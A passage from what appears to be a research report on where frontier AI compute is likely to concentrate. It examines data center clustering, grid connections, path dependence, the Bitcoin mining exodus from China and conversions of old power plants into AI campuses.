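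The strongest pressure is toward putting one organization in charge of the run, because multi-site training depends on dedicated fiber, compatible software and one party that can schedule all the chips at once. Separate parties working together over the ordinary internet have so far managed only runs less than a hundredth the size of a frontier run. The organization in charge doesn't have to own the hardware. OpenAI trains on Oracle's chips in Abilene and probably also on Microsoft's in Wisconsin, so a run could in principle use chips from two owners under one developer's control.

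## Why data centers gather in the same regions

Data centers gather in the same regions because they can share fiber, power equipment and experienced builders there. Some regions also have cheap power or land that would suit any operator, even with no other data centers nearby. These reasons explain fairly well where ordinary data centers are built, but sites that train frontier models have much less need to be near other data centers.

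Agglomeration economies are the savings a site gets from being near other sites, even those of competitors. They differ from economies of scale, which make a single site cheaper per megawatt as it grows, because ten buildings on one campus can share a grid connection, security team and store of spare parts. If q is the size of a site and Q is the capacity of all the other sites in its region, the cost per megawatt, c(q, Q), falls as q rises under economies of scale and as Q rises under agglomeration economies.

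Economies of scale alone would produce a few enormous sites that could be anywhere, while agglomeration economies give a company a reason to build next to its rivals. Their effects can look alike on a map. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, count 19 hyperscale facilities within 25 kilometers of Council Bluffs, Iowa, but all of them belong to Google, so much of this cluster may be one site by the definition used here. Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, has 127 within the same distance, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each operate some of them.

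### Sharing, matching and learning

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall described why firms in one trade stay close together. They can use the same specialized suppliers, hire from the same pool of skilled workers and learn from each other. *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2004) sorts the mechanisms behind this clustering into sharing, matching and learning.

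Data centers share substations, which connect them to the high-voltage grid. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) explain that a modern hyperscale campus needs 100 to 500 megawatts of continuous power, which usually requires a transmission line of at least 345 kilovolts nearby. A county that already has the equipment can add a campus at little extra cost, while one without it needs years of planning and construction. This advantage lasts only until the substation runs out of spare capacity, after which neighboring campuses compete for power.

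Data centers in the same region also share internet exchanges, buildings where many networks connect and pass traffic directly to each other. A network that joins an exchange with 100 others can reach all of them from one building, so big exchanges tend to attract more networks than small ones.

Matching workers with projects matters mostly in construction. Operators build large campuses in phases over many years, so where there are several campuses, electricians and contractors can move from one project to the next without leaving the area. Mike Turner, vice chair of Loudoun's county board, has said that the trade unions there all know what data centers need. A local pool of workers is useful but not essential, because builders can also travel. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng's finding that data centers in rural counties bring in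 many specialized services from elsewhere.

Local officials and utilities also learn from experience with data centers. A planning office that has approved twenty of them knows what to ask about noise, backup generators and cooling water, and can probably process the next application faster. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and experience can also teach officials and residents what to object to.

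### How Northern Virginia became the largest market

Northern Virginia's lead began with an internet exchange. According to the Richmond Fed, MAE-East, one of the first exchanges, opened in Washington, D.C., in the early 1990s and soon extended into Northern Virginia. It was one of four access points backed by the National Science Foundation, and it attracted other networks. America Online moved to Loudoun County in 1996, and the telecommunications company MCI WorldCom arrived around the same time. In 1998 Equinix, which rents out data center space, built its first large facility in Ashburn, now the center of "Data Center Alley". Fiber spread quickly through the area, and Amazon's cloud division opened its first Loudoun data center in 2006.

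Since 2010, Virginia has charged no sales tax on qualifying data center equipment. According to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, the exemption was due to run until 2035 and was a significant factor in the industry's rapid growth. Virginia Business reports that it cost the state $1 billion in fiscal 2024, up from $685 million a year earlier. The exemption can't have started the cluster, which was already more than a decade old in 2010, but it made staying cheaper. AI chips go out of date quickly, and operators save the tax again each time they replace their equipment.

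It is unclear how much the exemption matters today. Bahar and Wright estimate that state incentives are worth about 2 percent of the construction cost in a typical county with hyperscale data centers. But at least 35 states offer them, so a state that dropped its exemption could lose projects even if introducing the exemption never attracted many.

JLARC, the audit body of Virginia's legislature, also credits cheap, reliable energy, available land and closeness to major customers for the region's success. In 2024 it put Northern Virginia's share of reported data center capacity at 13 percent worldwide and 25 percent in the Americas. A more famous figure, that 70 percent of global internet traffic passes through Loudoun County, appears without a source in Bahar and Wright's paper on clusters, so it deserves little weight.

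### How much capacity the top markets hold

Twenty markets have 60 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity, and the next twenty have another 19 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center Locations* (2026). Fifteen of the top twenty are in the United States. Synergy, a market research company, tracks 21 cloud and internet companies, a much wider group than the five hyperscalers in this report.

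The leading markets' shares have fallen in the last two years. GlobeSt's *Where the Hyperscale Data Centers Are* (2024) gives the 2024 figures, Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Updates Its Ranking of the World's Top 20 Hyperscale Data Center Locations* (2025) gives those for 2025, and Oladimeji's *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity* (2026) gives separate 2026 shares for the two leading markets.

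| Date | Top 20 markets | Northern Virginia | Beijing | Top two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 62% | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| July 2025 | 62% | not given | not given | 20% |
| August 2026 | 60% | 11% | 6% | 17% |

The top two markets' share of worldwide capacity fell from 20 to 17 percent in the latest year, but together they still grew by roughly 15 percent, because worldwide capacity grew by 36 percent. Other markets grew faster, including Texas, which grew by 71 percent.

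These shares put the regional Herfindahl index between about 0.028 and 0.05. It would be lowest if the 18 markets below Beijing in the top twenty were equal in size, the next twenty were also equal, and the remaining 21 percent were scattered over countless small markets. It would be highest if the shares were as unequal as the ranking permits. Hyperscale capacity is therefore about as concentrated as it would be if it were split equally among 20 to 36 markets. The equivalent numbers for AI compute were fewer than two countries and fewer than nine owners.

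The comparison is rough because Synergy counts all hyperscale capacity, including ordinary cloud computing, and some of its "markets" are whole states, such as Oregon and Iowa. Even so, capacity seems much less concentrated by region than by country or owner.

### Cities for some, cheap land for others

Third-party providers, which rent data center space to many customers, choose different places from companies that run their own clouds. *Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) examines where third-party data centers entered the US market in 2018 and 2019 and compares them with the major cloud providers. The researchers chose those years because supply and demand were geographically stable before the pandemic. They used county-level data to model how population density, industry mix and operating costs predict where new centers open (Rice Business, *What Really Drives Data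 Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?*).

Third-party operators followed their customers. Every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one, while many mid-sized cities had none. Hospitals and financial firms will pay for a data center nearby because delays harm their work. Cloud providers built in a few places, more often outside cities, where land and power were cheap and they could build on a huge scale. Pan Fang and Greenstein saw little evidence that cloud providers would spread beyond a few such places.

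New data centers are still shifting toward low-density areas. Telecompetitor's *Data centers growing, especially in rural areas* reports Pew Research Center's finding that 87 percent of existing US data centers are in urban areas, but 67 percent of more than 1,500 planned ones are in rural areas. However, the planned count includes "land banked" projects, for which a company may have little more than a plot of land, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026).

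NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* roughly agrees with Pew. It reports that 73.5 percent of 4,283 US data centers, some of them still under development, are in urban areas as the Census Bureau defines them. Pew's existing and planned data centers together are about 69 percent urban. The NYU study also gives a higher figure, 97.5 percent, for metropolitan and micropolitan areas, but these are broader because they consist of whole counties, farmland included, and even Abilene, Texas, counts as metropolitan.

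*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo, Rozhkov and colleagues, 2026) modeled which features go with more data centers across 910 US cities, each including its surrounding area. Local power-generating capacity was the strongest predictor. A city one standard deviation above average in capacity had about 3.8 times as many data centers as a city with average capacity, other things equal. IT employment and broadband quality also mattered, and state tax incentives had a small effect.

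The factors rank differently for counties than for cities. Across 2,137 counties, broadband quality had more than twice the coefficient of generating capacity, and tax incentives had no detectable effect. Big cities have both more power plants and more data centers, so the city-level result may partly reflect city size. The model also counts buildings, so a small server hall has the same weight as a gigawatt campus.

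Data centers may also attract power plants, but the evidence is weak. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) compared US counties from 2010 to 2024 and found that multiplying a county's data center floor area by 2.7 was associated with about 3 megawatts of newly added generating capacity, while a single campus can need hundreds. The paper also estimated the effect for each year after a county's first data center opened, and the uncertainty range for the third-year increase included zero.

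### What happens around a new hyperscale data center

Both of Bahar and Wright's 2026 papers examine what changes after a data center opens. This is more informative than a map of existing data centers, which can't separate agglomeration from a good location because operators could all have picked the same county for its cheap power.

In the main paper, Bahar and Wright date the openings of about 770 US facilities and track 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. They compare each county with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of counties that never got one, with weights chosen to match the county's employment before the opening. They estimate the effect as the gap in employment that appears afterward. After six years, total private employment was 4 to 5 percent higher than in the synthetic control, and information-sector employment was 22 percent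 higher.

The information-sector gain depended on having several data centers. Counties with one large facility gained 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, while counties with two or more gained 26 percent. This looks like agglomeration, but operators may return to counties that were already doing well, so growth could partly explain the number of data centers. The study leaves out Northern Virginia and other early hubs because their old advantages would distort the comparison, so its results concern how new clusters start and don't explain why the largest one persists.

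The paper on clusters looks much closer to the buildings, using online job postings around 99 hyperscale data centers that opened between 2014 and 2024. Bahar and Wright draw rings around each one and compare the change in postings in an inner ring with the change 25 to 50 kilometers away. In simplified form, the estimate is

β = (log inner after − log inner before) − (log outer after − log outer before)

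The subtraction removes growth that the whole area shares. The postings exclude the hyperscale companies' own jobs.

| Type of employer | 0–5 km | 5–10 km | 10–25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing and hosting | +184% | +62% | +42% |
| Media and streaming | −27% | +133% | −19% |
| Web search and information | −46% | −41% | +59% |
| Software publishers | −57% | −14% | −70% |
| Technology consultants | −19% | −7% | −29% |
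| Drug research (as a check) | −1% | +10% | −6% |

The gain of 184 percent for data-processing firms is the best evidence here that data centers attract other data centers. These firms are largely colocation companies, which rent out data center space and benefit from a short fiber link to a big cloud site. Software publishers and technology consultants, which tend to stay in older technology hubs such as Seattle and Austin, show no gain at any distance. Drug research, which has no reason to follow data centers, hardly changes, so a general fault in the method is less likely.

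The 184 percent figure, roughly 92 extra active postings a month around each site, comes from only 17 data centers, and Bahar and Wright treat it as a sign of direction, not a precise estimate. Postings also don't directly measure construction, because a colocation company that refills jobs at an old facility adds to the count just like one that opens a new facility. The rest of the table is less consistent than the paper's account that each type of firm settles at its own distance. Media firms gain in one ring but lose in the next ring inward, and search firms lose in two of the three rings.

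One of the county-level results reverses in recent years. Employment in "other information services", a category that long included web portals and internet publishers, rose by 49 percent in counties with hyperscale data centers and fell by 4 percent in those with only colocation. Among counties whose first data center opened after 2016, it fell by 61 percent with hyperscale and rose by 152 percent with colocation. This later group includes only eleven hyperscale counties and four colocation counties, and changes in the official categories moved some firms out of this one. The recent numbers are too weak to show that the earlier pattern has reversed, but they are the closest in time to the AI boom and don't support assuming that the pattern will continue.

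The two papers also explain the gains differently. The main one attributes them to local suppliers, such as fiber contractors. The other, dated eight days later, finds that telecommunications jobs grow by similar amounts with either type of data center, and attributes the gains to customers who want to be near the computers. Which explanation is right matters a lot for frontier compute, because any training site needs suppliers but its customers can be anywhere.

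### Does this apply to training?

Training doesn't need to happen near users, because a model has no users until it is trained and can then run somewhere else. Even a chatbot can run far from its users, since putting the chips 2,000 kilometers away adds only 20 milliseconds to a round trip and an answer usually takes seconds. Some uses, such as controlling machines in real time, need faster responses. Bahar and Wright point to small "inference zones" near cloud regions, but their source is CoreSite, a company that rents out data center space and benefits from the idea.

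An internet exchange, the advantage that started Northern Virginia's cluster, is also of little use to a training run. The developer needs a route on which to lay or lease private fiber rather than a building where hundreds of networks meet.

Power equipment and builders still matter, though less than they do for ordinary data centers. At least 868 US counties with no large data center had a substation of 345 kilovolts or more, according to Bahar and Wright's main paper. Many of those substations probably have too little spare capacity, but a developer still has many regions to consider. A very large site can also outgrow the infrastructure it might share with other data centers. Colossus 2 uses more than 1,000 megawatts, while the same paper gives a range of 100 to 500 megawatts for a hyperscale campus. At that size a developer may have to pay for new substations anyway, which removes much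 of the reason to build near an existing one.

Hyperscale data centers can grow in rural areas without many other firms nearby. Quincy, Washington, has 12 Microsoft facilities, and Prineville, Oregon, has 12 that belong to Apple and Meta. Few other firms that use a lot of computing have moved near either town after a decade or more, but the sites have kept growing. This fits economies of scale better than agglomeration, the benefit of locating near other firms.

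AI sites are already distributed differently from data centers in general. Ancona and colleagues count 667 data centers in Virginia and 429 in Texas, but Epoch AI's list of large AI sites has more than twice as many in Texas as in Virginia. The list's thin coverage of older data centers must lower Virginia's count, but the newer sites are the ones that matter for a forecast.

The locations of the five largest AI sites are weaker evidence of clustering. Two of them, Prometheus near Columbus and Fairwater Atlanta, are in the ten metropolitan areas with the most data centers. Those areas have 45 percent of all US data centers, so we would expect about two of the five sites to be there by chance.

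### How far a regional forecast can go

The degree of regional concentration is easier to forecast than which regions will lead. The top twenty markets' share of hyperscale capacity fell by only two percentage points between 2024 and 2026, even though three of the twenty were replaced in the last year alone. The top twenty markets will quite probably still have more than half of the capacity a few years from now. This forecast is mainly an extrapolation from three rankings, with some support from what is known about shared power equipment and builders.

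The same rankings give reason for caution in predicting which regions will lead. Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* (2026) reports that Northern Virginia fell from fifteen points to eleven in two years, and that planned projects already lean toward Texas and the Midwest.

For frontier training, agglomeration justifies only a mild preference for regions that already have large data centers. None of these studies follows training sites before and after they open, and the strongest result, the 184 percent figure, concerns colocation companies that want to be near a cloud. A forecaster choosing between two regions should give more weight to a gigawatt of available power than to a hundred existing data centers.

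## Why regions keep or lose their lead

A region can keep its lead in an industry long after the original reason for that lead has gone, an effect economists call path dependence. Northern Virginia may be an example, since its data centers first clustered around an internet exchange that is of little use to a training run. Whether frontier compute stays in the leading regions in the same way depends on how soon those regions fill up and which parts of a data center can move.

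### How an industry gets stuck

Brian Arthur's *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* models firms that choose a region one after another. Each firm adds a region's own advantages, such as cheap power, to the benefits of being near the firms already there. Because firms have different needs and arrive in random order, which region gets ahead depends partly on chance.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the worse region can win. Let the value of each region to a new site be

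value of A = 1 + 0.1 × (number of sites in A)

value of B = 2 + 0.1 × (number of sites in B)

B is the better place, so if both regions were empty, the first site would go there. But suppose A got a head start for some reason that no longer matters, and B is still empty. With 10 sites, A is worth 2, the same as B. With 11, it is worth 2.1, so the next site goes to A, and so does every site after that, because each arrival widens the gap. Once A has a hundred sites, it is worth 11 to each site's owner. If all hundred sites were in B, each owner would get 12, but an owner who moved there alone would get about 2.

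A government could break the deadlock by paying newcomers to choose B until B caught up. If A has 15 sites, this takes a total subsidy of about 1.5 units, spread over six newcomers. If A has 20 sites, it takes about 5.5 units, spread over eleven. The cost rises much faster than the lead, which fits the conclusion of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) that ordinary taxes and subsidies don't easily undo this kind of lock-in.

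Congestion can undo a region's lead without anyone paying for it. Suppose region A has enough land and grid capacity for 20 sites, and congestion from each site beyond that subtracts 0.3 from the region's value. Above 20 sites, the value of A is 1 + 0.1n − 0.3(n − 20) = 7 − 0.2n, where n is the number of sites there.

| Sites in A | Value of A | Value of B (empty) | Next site goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
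| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2 | either |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2 | A |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2 | either |
| 26 | 1.8 | 2 | B |

Once A passes 25 sites, newcomers turn to B, and the first one there makes B more attractive to the next. A keeps its 26 sites but gets no more, so by the time B has 74, A's share has fallen from 100 percent to 26 percent. In a milder form of the same process, Northern Virginia and Beijing have recently lost share of hyperscale capacity because they grew more slowly than other markets.

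Arthur also proved, more generally, that if the gains from having neighbors grow without limit, one region is certain to end up with the whole industry. If they level off, one region may still take everything, or the regions may share the industry as if neighbors didn't matter.

In a variant of the toy example, half of all operators prefer A by 1 unit, half prefer B by 1 unit, and they arrive in random order. Each neighbor is again worth 0.1 units. Operators follow their own preferences until one region is 11 sites ahead, which takes 121 arrivals on average, and then everyone picks the leader. If the gains instead stop growing at 15 sites, a region can win everything only by getting 11 sites ahead before the other has five, which has about a 2 percent chance of happening. Otherwise, the two regions share the industry indefinitely.

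### Japanese cities, portage towns and German airports

To learn how often real places get stuck, economists have to look beyond models to large shocks that came from outside the economy. Three well-known studies of such shocks seem to disagree.

Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in the 66 Japanese cities it targeted, while most other cities escaped nearly untouched. Davis and Weinstein (2001), in *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, used this contrast to follow 303 cities. In simplified form, they estimated

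growth after the war = (ρ − 1) × growth during the war + other influences

where growth means the change in a city's share of the population, and ρ (rho) is the fraction of the wartime shock that remained. If ρ is 1, a bombed city never regains its place. If ρ is 0, it recovers completely. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of wartime growth that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict.

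"Bones, Bombs, and Break Points", a study of Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War, estimated that the bombing's effect on cities' relative sizes had disappeared by 1960. When the study allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed more than 20 percent of the population, returned to its prewar trend. Government reconstruction money explained very little of the cities' recovery.

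Davis and Weinstein concluded that lasting natural features, such as harbors and plains, largely decide which places are big. Japan's regions ranked in much the same order by population density in 1998 as in 1600, with a correlation of 0.83. But the population became more concentrated. The five largest regions' share rose from 25 percent in 1920 to 41 percent in 1998, an increase that Davis and Weinstein thought agglomeration might explain.

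A quick recovery doesn't prove that natural advantages were responsible. *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) found that Hiroshima's layout recovered within five years, which its model explains by strong agglomeration forces. The model also has an alternative equilibrium, so the old layout was not the only possible one. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a study in which West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, but East German cities diverged from that pattern.

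Some American towns kept their buildings but lost their natural advantage. Boats coming down many southern rivers had to stop at the last rapids before the coast, where traders moved the cargo overland or onto ships. This is called portage, and Richmond, Virginia, grew up around it at the falls of the James River. Canals and railroads later made the stop unnecessary. The average county at such falls went from having 13.1 percent of the water-transport jobs on its river in 1880 to 2.6 percent in 1930.

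The towns remained after portage became obsolete, and a century or more later they were not slowly shrinking. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) found that in 2000, census tracts within 15 miles of an old portage site had about three times the population density of otherwise similar places in the same river basin. (The paper gives the difference as about 110 percent, but that figure is a difference in logarithms.)

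Bleakley and Lin checked whether old investments were keeping people at the portage sites. Housing from the portage era made up only a small part of the current stock, and a smaller part at portage sites than elsewhere. They also found no sign that transport infrastructure explained the persistence. They favor coordination as the explanation. They think people and firms want to be near each other and could do so in many places, so they gather where a town already exists. In later work quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they argue more firmly that leftover capital can't account for such persistence.

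Of the three cases, German airports most resemble a data center hub, because they combine expensive construction with a network. Berlin had 30.8 percent of German air passengers in 1937, and Frankfurt had 9.5 percent. The postwar division of Germany cut West Berlin off from its surroundings, and by 1988 Frankfurt had 36.5 percent of West German passengers to Berlin's 8.4 percent. The hub stayed in Frankfurt after Germany reunified in 1990. *History and industry location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2011) interprets this as a shift from one stable location to another.

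An earlier version, Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), shows that local demand can't explain Frankfurt's lead. About 4.6 million departing passengers started their journey within 50 kilometers of Frankfurt's airport, compared with 5.1 million for Berlin. Frankfurt led because 75 percent of the passengers changing planes in Germany did so there. The study then asks whether moving the hub would pay. In simplified form, it would only if

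yearly gain ÷ discount rate > cost of building the new hub

An extra 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth between €0.8 and €0.9 billion, assuming a generous profit of €10 each and a discount rate of 3 percent. Berlin's planned new terminals were expected to cost about €2 billion and would have been at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt. Several German cities could have supported the hub, but none was enough better than Frankfurt to justify the cost of rebuilding it there.

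### When history wins

Part of the disagreement comes from geography. Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural conditions vary more within Japan than within the fairly flat Midwest and coastal South. If only a few places suit a large city, people will return to them after a disaster, but where dozens are about equally good, whichever got ahead first can stay ahead.

The shocks also differed. Bombing destroyed buildings but left harbors, plains and property rights, while railroads removed the advantage of the rapids without destroying the towns. People in both countries ended up where a city already was, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. Redding and colleagues add that wartime bombing may have been too brief to change long-term investment decisions. Germany's division lasted more than 40 years, and in polls from the 1980s fewer than 10 percent of West Germans expected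 reunification in their lifetime, so investors had good reason to build in Frankfurt.

History determines where activity concentrates when the alternatives are nearly equal and moving is expensive, especially if a disruption lasts long enough for people to build somewhere else. If places differ by more than the cost of moving, natural advantages matter more. Economists can't yet say exactly when one outweighs the other. *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* (2020), a paper by Jeffrey Lin and Ferdinand Rauch, says only that history "(sometimes)" matters and calls for better evidence on when.

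Ordinary cloud computing in Northern Virginia looks a lot like the Frankfurt hub, because a rival region would have to attract many networks at once. Training sites gain much less from their neighbors. If each neighbor in the first toy example were worth 0.02 instead of 0.1, region A would need a head start of more than 50 sites to beat B, and with congestion beyond 20 sites, no head start would be enough. Frontier training has many possible locations, so history could easily affect where the first large sites go, but those sites probably do little to attract later ones.

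### The Bitcoin mining exodus

Bitcoin mining shows what happens when a government drives out computing that can move easily. Miners run specialized machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. The machines work independently and need no customers nearby, so miners largely put them where power is cheap. The network's hashrate, or total speed, is usually stated in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second.

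Chinese bitcoin miners were already moving their machines every year. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent during the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. Over the same months, the share of Xinjiang, which relied mainly on coal, fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent.

China banned mining in June 2021. The estimates below come from Rauchs and from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

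| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China had lost more than a third of its share before the ban, so the ban can't be the whole explanation. But the ban did cause the worldwide hashrate to drop suddenly, to 57 exahashes per second in late June 2021. By late December it was back at 194, close to its earlier level, so it took about six months to move or replace a large part of the industry's computing.

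The reported zero for China is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers get their data from a few mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. In 2021 the sample covered only about 37 percent of the network. Miners can also hide their location behind a foreign internet connection. Germany and Ireland together had 5 percent of the reported hashrate in January 2022, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either country.

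China's reported share then jumped from zero to 22 percent in one month, too fast to be explained by new capacity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had never stopped, and had hidden their location by using foreign connections until they felt safe using Chinese ones. The estimates therefore exaggerate both the collapse and the recovery. The rise of the United States is more believable, because its share was even higher in January, when Chinese miners were visible again. US hashrate had grown 4.5-fold in a year.

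Kazakhstan's boom was short. As in the toy model, the newcomers used up the spare capacity that had attracted them. Power outages and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised taxes and began cracking down on unregistered mines.

AI chips would be harder to move. A mining machine can run on its own in a shed, whereas a training cluster needs fast links among thousands of chips and usually liquid cooling. Leaving the chips idle during a move is also expensive. At the prices Epoch AI used for its 10-gigawatt design, the server racks for one gigawatt cost about $15 billion, so an owner who writes them off over five years loses $250 million for each idle month. Sending advanced chips to some countries requires a US export license, so an owner might have nowhere legal to take them.

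A region could still lose most of its share of frontier compute quickly, even if all its existing chips stayed in place and kept running. The world's stock has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a region with 30 percent of the stock that received no more chips would have 10 percent after one year and about 3 percent after two. A ban on new installations would reduce a country's share almost as fast as China's mining ban did.

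### From coal plant to Bitcoin mine to AI campus

Some power sites have stayed in use while everything on them changed. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, in Barker, New York, is the clearest case. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s Lake Mariner Campus* relies mostly on Nazar Khan, the company's chief operating and technology officer, for the site's history.

Lake Mariner was a coal plant on the shore of Lake Ontario. Khan says the company acquired it in 2016 with a commitment to end coal generation, and the plant closed in 2020. The site still has two 345-kilovolt transmission lines that are part of the backbone of New York's grid, and it benefits from hydropower from Niagara and Quebec.

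TeraWulf first used the connection for Bitcoin mining. Khan recalls that around 2018 a conventional data center needed perhaps 40 megawatts and had dozens of customers, which made it a poor match for a power plant. Mining could use far more power and had no customers to keep online, so TeraWulf switched the machines off when electricity was expensive.

AI companies then became better customers for the same power. TeraWulf has signed long-term commitments with Core42, an AI infrastructure provider, and with Fluidstack, a cloud company whose commitments at the site Google backs financially. The campus may eventually support 750 megawatts. Schneider Electric and its subsidiary Motivair have delivered more than $290 million of power and cooling equipment, most of which a Bitcoin mine would not need. The same transmission lines have served three different uses of the site in roughly six years.

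TeraWulf is trying to repeat this in Hawesville, Kentucky, at a former aluminum smelter that has five independent transmission lines and drew about 480 megawatts continuously for forty years. Khan's company sells access to sites like these, so his enthusiasm for old industrial land is unsurprising, but other developers are pursuing them too.

According to Blum (2025), developers are drawn to former coal plants and other sites with existing grid connections because these let an AI project avoid a wait of about two years. Homer City, once Pennsylvania's largest coal plant, closed in 2023. Developers plan to replace it with an AI campus and the country's largest gas-fired power plant, opening in 2027. They also plan a gas plant for AI at Shippingport, on the site of a coal plant that closed in 2019. In the Texas Panhandle, a cryptocurrency mine is due to become a data center complex.

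The energy research firm Enverus estimates that developers could convert at least 70 gigawatts of retired US coal capacity to cleaner power sources. That is far more than the 1.2 gigawatts of IT power at Colossus 2, but the estimate covers all uses of power, and much of the converted capacity will serve homes and factories. Some coal plants are also staying open longer because the grid needs them. Brandon Shores in Maryland, which was due to close in 2025, will run until 2029.

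These conversions move AI compute to places that would otherwise have little to attract it. Barker has no cluster of data centers and no internet exchange that would draw them. Its advantage comes from an earlier decision to burn coal there. In this it resembles the portage towns, but Bleakley and Lin found no old asset that explained why those towns survived. At Lake Mariner, two transmission lines explain almost all of the site's advantage. Barker's advantage will shrink if other places get equally good connections.

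### What stays put, and for how long

An asset ties compute to a place if it can't move and is hard to replace elsewhere. The lifetimes below are rough engineering and accounting norms, because large AI campuses are too new to have a track record.

| Asset | Can it move? | Typical life | Hard to replace elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | yes | 3 to 6 years | mainly when chips are scarce |
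| Cooling and backup power | partly | 10 to 20 years | somewhat |
| Buried fiber | no | 20 to 30 years | rarely |
| Permits and zoning | no | often decades, with renewals | yes, where residents object |
| Lines and substations | no | 40 years or more | yes |

Grid connections do the most to keep a region in the lead. They last for decades, and money alone can't always buy a new one quickly. Permits help for the same reason, but they are less secure because a government can refuse to renew them or add conditions. Fiber also lasts a long time and can't be moved, but it matters less because it is a small part of the cost of a frontier site, and a developer with a gigawatt of power will usually lay the fiber to reach it.

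Chips barely tie compute to a place, because owners could install the replacements somewhere else. They will usually use the same building if it can cool the new chips, because the power is already there. More efficient chips can then provide more compute from the same power connection. With hardware as efficient as Abilene's, for example, Amazon's New Carlisle site would have almost 1.3 million H100e instead of 818,000.

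Owners will probably replace most of the chips now in use by 2031, while nearly all of today's large grid connections will still be working. Regions with those connections are therefore unlikely to lose their frontier compute altogether, but their lead is much less secure. At current growth rates, most of the compute that will exist in 2031 has not been built yet, so a region with no room for new connections could fall behind within two or three years.

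## How power supply and local opposition spread new sites

The wait for electricity is pushing new US data centers beyond Northern Virginia, mainly toward Texas and the Midwest. But it has not yet stopped the largest sites from growing, and it does little to spread compute among countries or owners. Local opposition delays many projects and probably moves some of them, usually not very far.

### From request to power

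A developer who wants grid power sends the utility a connection request with the site's location, size and opening date. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then simulate the grid with the new load, including on days of extreme demand and after the sudden loss of a line or power plant. If any equipment would overload, they work out what to add. The developer usually signs a long contract and posts a deposit before the utility orders transformers and builds the substation and lines.

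*Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that large loads, which it defines as those above 20 megawatts, wait up to seven years to connect to the grid in some regions. The consultancy KPMG puts the delay at up to four years. Both figures are maximums, so a typical wait is probably shorter. Quartz (2026) reports that new power plants take an average of over eight years to go from application to operation in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia and Ohio.

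Utilities rarely publish waiting times by size of load, but size largely determines what they have to build. A load of a few tens of megawatts can often use an existing substation. A campus of several hundred megawatts usually needs its own, and the equipment is slow to arrive. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites lead times of two to five years for transformers in 2024, up from less than one in 2020, and almost three years for high-voltage circuit breakers. According to the paper, the slowest and most expensive upgrades often involve expanding the transmission system for its most stressed hours. Sites above a gigawatt are the most likely to need this expansion.

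Such sites also run into the limits of individual power lines. Planners want service to continue after any one line fails, so a site that draws P megawatts over n equal lines, each able to carry C megawatts, needs

(n − 1) × C ≥ P

A 345-kilovolt line can carry very roughly 1,000 MW over a short distance. Two such lines are enough for the 750 MW that Lake Mariner may eventually use. Colossus 2 needs 1.5 to 1.7 GW, including cooling and losses, so it would take three lines if the grid supplied all its power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report the Electric Power Research Institute prepared with Epoch AI, projects that a single frontier training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030. One site of that size would take five such lines, or fewer at a higher voltage.

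The wider grid also has to carry the power. xAI's first Memphis cluster, at 150 MW, drew 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand, according to EPRI, which puts that peak at about 3 GW. Colossus 2, in the same city, needs about half that much by itself.

Grid operators also have to plan for a large site suddenly disconnecting. In July 2024, a fault on a Northern Virginia power line led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power, and some 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid almost at once. One multi-gigawatt site could cause a bigger drop by itself.

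### Room for data centers that can cut back

Utilities build the grid for a few hours of extreme demand, so much of it is idle the rest of the year. Norris and colleagues estimated how much new load would fit if it cut back during those hours. They covered 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each area, which together serve 95 percent of US peak load. For each one, they added a constant load L to hourly demand and found the L that reached a chosen curtailment rate. In simplified form,

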